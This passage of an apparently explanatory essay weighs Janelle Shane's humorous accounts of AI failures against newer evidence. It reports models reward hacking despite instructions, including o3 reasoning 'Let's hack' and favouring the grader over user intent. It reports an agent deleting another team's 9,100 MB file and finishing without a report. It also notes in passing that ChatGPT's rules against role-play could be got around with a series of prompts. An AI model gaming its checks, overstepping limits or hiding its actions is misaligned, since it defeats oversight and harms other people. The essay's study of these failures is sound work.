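| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The differences between the rows may well be due to chance, but no instruction came close to stopping the behaviour. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a separate set of tests posted on LessWrong, also found that OpenAI's o3 model often gamed its tasks despite instructions not to.

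This is hard to explain as a failure to understand the problem. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Rogero quotes passages that OpenAI's models produced during training. In one, the model works out how to make a program skip the real task and still pass its test, then ends with "Let's hack." This doesn't prove that the model understands as a human would, but the text correctly describes the exploit as separate from the task, and Karl Sims's falling towers produced nothing comparable. Other cases are less clear-cut. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale, and the benchmark's author thinks that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

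An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, gives more direct evidence about the cause. The researchers trained o3 on assumptions about what users and developers wanted and about what the grading program would reward, then tested what it did when the two conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and did so more as training went on. As in the larger-model test, one would expect this if the objective is at fault, though here the change was more training rather than a bigger model.

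### Which principles survive

Shane's claim that AI doesn't really understand the problem and her comparison of AI to a worm have both become much less accurate for text. The claim is still more accurate for images, although a few more years of progress could change that too.

Shane's principle that AI does exactly what people tell it to do still holds, but only if "what people tell it to do" means the score used in training rather than the request a user types. In METR's test, people told the model not to cheat, and it mostly cheated anyway. Shane's robot stories didn't need this distinction because an evolutionary algorithm has no instructions apart from its score. Her principle about the path of least resistance needs no such change, and Rogero's examples of models looking for leaked answers instead of solving the problem fit it well.

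The age of an example matters less than the critics suggest. Sims's toppling creatures are more than twenty years older than Shane's paint colours, but they are a better guide to how current AI systems go wrong.

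## Do hand-picked outputs and human-sounding descriptions mislead?

Shane hand-picks the output she shows her readers, so it is not typical, and she is open about this. In an interview for the magazine The Believer soon after her book came out, she told Maxwell Neely-Cohen that she picks "one out of maybe a hundred things" for her blog and then puts her picks in a particular order. She said that a raw list of machine-written cookie names is boring and that it takes a person to make it worth reading.

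### Choosing the prompt and the model

Before Shane picks outputs, she chooses a prompt, a model and a temperature, and each of these choices also affects how strange the text will be.

Shane's drawing prompts for October 2020 came from a short story that she started and GPT-3 continued. In it, a space station's control system asks two alarmed humans to draw 31 things. GPT-3 generated the items, including "Intergalactic space ferrets" and "Tiny chocolate pants". Shane told readers of AI Weirdness that she was "hand-curating" the results because many were terrible, and she published some of the rejects. A few were nearly impossible to draw, such as shadow puppetry in total darkness. One whole list was dull: a rock, a pile of logs, soil, sticks.

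Shane told Penumbric that newer text generators write sentences that follow from one another, but the results tend to be boring, so she pokes at a program until it "begins to act non-human again". This is a sensible way to find a program's weak points, but the resulting text is a poor sample of its usual behaviour.

The person who writes the prompt may also deserve much of the credit for the joke. The blogger Goedecke argues this about a famous comic text involving a bottomless pit, writing that GPT-3 competently filled in the rest of the text but "didn't tell the joke". Goedecke is criticising how people discuss AI humour in general, but the criticism applies fairly well to the space station, since Shane came up with the premise.

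For stranger material, Shane often turned to Ada, the smallest of four versions of GPT-3. In the AI Weirdness post *New breakfast cereals from AI*, she gave the same four real cereals to Ada and to DaVinci, the largest version. Ada's additions included "Original Cool Ranch Cheese and Dried Cranberry Oatmeal" and "Two Finger Bobops". In *AI explains human quirks*, she published DaVinci's list and offered subscribers some "VERY weird" ones from Ada as a bonus. Someone who saw only Ada's work would badly underestimate GPT-3, although Shane labels each version's output.

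Selection can hide the difference between models. For AI Weirdness' *AI-generated Valentine's Cards*, Shane picked her favourites from all four versions, and afterwards she wasn't sure that Ada's were any worse. Ada's unselected output could be very dull. In an unedited list of its candy-heart messages that Shane published on AI Weirdness, nine of the twelve were "apple pie". Curie, the second-largest version, produced "I am the best" twelve times. Readers who know small models only from Shane's favourites may therefore think the models are sillier, but also more inventive, than they are.

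### Turning up the temperature

In 2017 Shane lowered the temperature, a setting that makes text odder when raised, to get better paint names. According to a footnote in *Four Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network*, applying a temperature $T$ means raising every probability to the power $1/T$, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to candidate $i$ for the next word or letter, and $q_i$ is the probability that the program actually picks it. At $T = 1$ the two are equal. Above 1, unlikely candidates catch up with likely ones. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model has only three candidates for the next word:

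| Temperature | Obvious word | Unusual word | Bizarre word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.2 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 2.0% |
| 2.0 | 70.3% | 22.2% | 7.4% |

These differences add up over a sentence. If the model picked ten words in a row with these same odds, the chance of at least one bizarre word would be about 10% at a temperature of 1.0, 18% at 1.2 and 54% at 2.0. The effect can be larger in practice because each bizarre word becomes part of the text the model continues.

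Shane's results fit this. For AI Weirdness' *A.I.nktober* (2019), she retrained GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on a few years of drawing prompts, which it memorised within seconds. At a temperature of 1.0, it mostly repeated words from the list or filled the screen with dots. At 1.4, it produced run-on chains such as "dust fleeting caveless few flee furious", and she had to search through long stretches of garbled text for usable lines. For AI Weirdness' *Botober 2023*, she used GPT-4 and found that low temperatures gave dull repetition and high ones gave garbage. A setting of 1.2 worked best, but she still had to generate text repeatedly to collect 31 lines of a reasonable length.

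Shane also used the low end of the scale while training her first paint network, checking its progress at what AI Weirdness calls the "lowest-creativity setting" to see what it had learned for sure. Output at that setting is a better guide to a model's knowledge than output at 1.4. A blunder at 1.4 is partly Shane's own doing, because she has set the program to pick words that the model gave a low probability.

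### What ten funny answers can prove

Suppose a blogger wants ten absurd answers for a post. The blogger would need about 200 samples from a model that gives absurd answers 5% of the time ($10/0.05$), but only about 17 from a model that gives them 60% of the time ($10/0.6$). The two lists would look alike, even though the second model gives absurd answers twelve times as often.

Shane's rough figure of one in a hundred has the same consequence. If she reads 100 outputs from a model that is absurd only 3% of the time, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one good joke, since $1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95$. The joke proves that the failure can happen, but it is almost no evidence of how often it does.

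People draw conclusions about a model's ability from the outputs Shane selects. Ullmann's *Can I see your parts list* suggests, based on a handful of chat-up lines that Shane published, that GPT-3 should probably stick to tasks other than flirting. That may well be true, but a few selected lines can't establish it.

The simplest remedy is to say how the examples were chosen. arr.am's *GPT-3*, a 2020 collection of experiments, does this well. It says that the responses in one essay were picked as the best. For a comparison of four prompts, it prints the first five stories from each and says that 4 of 24 attempts were left out because they were not stories. Shane often does something similar on her blog, where she labels unedited lists and prints rejects. She is less careful in her TED talk, where she introduces Turdly and three other paint names with "here's what the AI actually came up with",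 and a listener could easily take them for typical.

Selection does little to weaken her main argument, though, because one toppling robot proves that a scoring rule can reward something its designer did not want. The robot stories are selected too, since researchers remember the funny ones, and Peter Krcah's flawed score often produced robots that really jumped. But the score was still flawed, and a designer who had heard the story would know to look for that kind of flaw.

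How often a system cheats matters to someone deciding whether to use it. METR's 2025 figures covered one model's cheating. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It compares how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating can mean interfering with the program that grades the agent, meeting a target in a way that defeats its purpose, or overstepping a limit on what the agent may do. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

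That anecdote would fit comfortably on AI Weirdness, but a buyer choosing an agent needs to know how often each one cheats, which the anecdote doesn't show. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A blogger would need about 1,250 runs to collect ten cheats from Astra and about 16 from Flash, and could write an equally entertaining post about either. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so even two models from the same company can differ nearly eightfold.

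Someone still had to choose the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge how typical the scenarios are. A company that wants to know how often an agent will cheat on the company's own work would have to measure that itself.

### Does laughing at a failure hide the risk?

Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) warn in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* that some AI failures look so harmless that casual observers take them for cute behaviour. One of their examples is a robot with a smiley face that stopped obeying astronauts on the International Space Station. People compared it to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the comparison obscured the ordinary danger of a computer failing in a critical place. Scott and Yampolskiy describe two other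 results as "so funny as to be equally disarming". Neither result was Shane's; both came from Vice articles, one about machine-written descriptions of Bitcoin and the other about predicted pornography searches.

They cite three of Shane's posts in their notes but don't name her in the text. They class the hallucinated sheep she wrote about as an accident that someone could have prevented with some difficulty, in the same paragraph as the disarming jokes. They cite her post on the jumping robots when they write that evolutionary algorithms are so innovative at breaking rules that the algorithms suggest "a path towards unbounded risk". So at least two people writing about AI safety read her funny stories and came away more worried, though they are not typical readers.

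Scott and Yampolskiy offer no evidence about how typical readers react, and Shane offers only a little. She told Neely-Cohen that she still meets people who thank her because they used to be afraid of Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, "and now I realize…". Her quotation ends before the readers explain what they now realise. They may have stopped worrying about Skynet and started worrying about biased hiring software, as Shane hoped, or they may simply have stopped worrying, which would support Scott and Yampolskiy's criticism.

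Shane defends the jokes on the grounds that people remember them. Glitches are "a fun way to get some intuition to take with you", she told Scientific American. She gives the example of someone who wonders whether AI could label all the images in a presentation. That person could easily forget a general warning that the software is not completely accurate, but would probably check the labels if they remembered the spotless giraffe. In *The shitposting zone*, Read praises Shane's blog for much the same reason. Read writes that breaking a language model in funny ways is more engaging than testing it on hard problems of logic and memory, but concedes that the hard problems make for better science.

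Her argument is convincing but limited. People can learn from the giraffe example to check, but not how much checking is worth the effort. A joke also doesn't have to hide the danger if the person telling it includes the consequences. When Shane described Robert Feldt's simulated aircraft landings, she pointed out that the perfect score would have killed the pilot. Her paint names harm no one, so readers have to work out the serious implications themselves.

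Scott and Yampolskiy write that today a program writes a joke that isn't funny, tomorrow screening software hires the wrong people, and next week a system fails to protect a power grid. Cawley (2026) makes a similar claim about Gray Swan's results in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The claim is more plausible for cheating than for bad jokes. An agent that deletes another team's file to meet a target could do the same thing on a more important system, but a program that writes a bad joke because it has seen too few good ones has little in common with software that protects a power grid.

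### Worms, hackers and squirrels

Many of Shane's jokes describe programs as if they were people or small animals. In her TED talk, she asks whether the ice cream AI was "trying to do what we asked" and compares the computing power of real AI to an earthworm's. She says that a program trained in a simulation will learn to "hack into the simulation's math errors and harvest them for energy". In her Penumbric interview, she calls algorithms "sneaky". In the cereal post, she writes that DaVinci "definitely understood the assignment" and that Ada "didn't understand".

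The objection to such language is older than her blog. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked researchers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He called these names "wishful mnemonics", because researchers who used them were assuming what they still had to prove. He suggested renaming the routine G0034 and seeing whether anybody still believed it understood anything. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, another computer scientist, lists wishful mnemonics as one of four fallacies in thinking about AI. She warns that they can mislead the public and shape how experts think about their own systems. Wyse (2019) adds that human-sounding descriptions of neural networks can make them seem magical or stoke fears that machines will become "more" than human.

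McDermott, Mitchell and Wyse do not criticize Shane by name. McDermott wrote four decades before she started blogging, and Mitchell and Wyse discuss how people talk about AI generally. But their objection to words that credit programs with abilities also applies to words that credit them with motives, as Shane's descriptions of her robots do. An evolutionary algorithm copies the designs that score well, without trying to do anything. The word "trying" suggests that the program understood the request and carried it out badly, so a reader might think the remedy is to explain the request more clearly. A clearer explanation would not have helped Karl Sims, because his program selected designs only by their scores.

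Wyse takes behaviours that people associate with creativity and gives a mechanism for each. It is fair to ask whether Shane's words also correspond to mechanisms, and most of them do. "Hack" describes how some movements gain energy from the simulation's small arithmetic errors and so score well. "Sneaky" also has a mechanism behind it, because Shane explains that a program with no information about race can use ZIP codes to copy biased decisions, and that training rewards it for copying them. "Didn't understand" is less specific. Shane suggests that Ada may not have understood that the examples were cereal, or how cereal works, or how people talk about food, and it is impossible to tell which from the output.

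The objection to human-sounding descriptions is weaker for today's language models than for Sims's creatures. Some of these models write out a plan to skip the real task, so "hack" describes something in their text. "Trying to do what we asked" is harder to defend now, because METR's instructions not to cheat had little effect.

McDermott and Mitchell argue from examples that such words change what readers believe, but they don't test this on readers. Shane also often describes AI in ways that make it sound unlike a person. She says in the talk that working with AI is less like working with another person than with "some kind of weird force of nature". She told Neely-Cohen that AI, like fire, has no internal directive to kill people. In an AI Weirdness post, she attributes GPT-3's confident false facts about dinosaurs to what its training had rewarded.

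Shane's most direct argument against treating programs as people is her AI Weirdness post *Interview with a squirrel*. In 2022 a Google engineer became convinced that the company's language model, LaMDA, was conscious, partly because of how it described its experience in an interview. In response, Shane gave GPT-3 an introduction stating that the AI was secretly a squirrel, then interviewed it as a reporter would. GPT-3 answered that being a squirrel was very exciting and involved a lot of food. It answered just as readily when cast as a tyrannosaurus, a former vacuum cleaner and the Chicago River.

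Shane anticipates the complaint that her questions were leading, and answers that the interviews about consciousness led the model in the same way. GPT-3's training text contained many examples of how people expect a conscious AI to talk. She made the same point in Marketplace's *With modern chatbots, AI weirdness reaches new heights* (2023) about a Microsoft chatbot that had declared its love for a New York Times reporter. She said that the more a user asks a chatbot whether it feels upset, the more likely it is to produce familiar science fiction. When she tried the squirrel interview on ChatGPT, its rules against such pretending interfered, but a series of prompts could get around them.

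Shane reports GPT-3's answers "verbatim, unedited", but she doesn't mention how many interviews she ran, so she may have selected which answers to publish. That hardly matters here, because if a model will describe being a squirrel even once without being one, its description of being conscious is poor evidence that it is conscious. The experiment leaves open whether any AI has experiences, but it shows that asking an AI is a bad way to find out.
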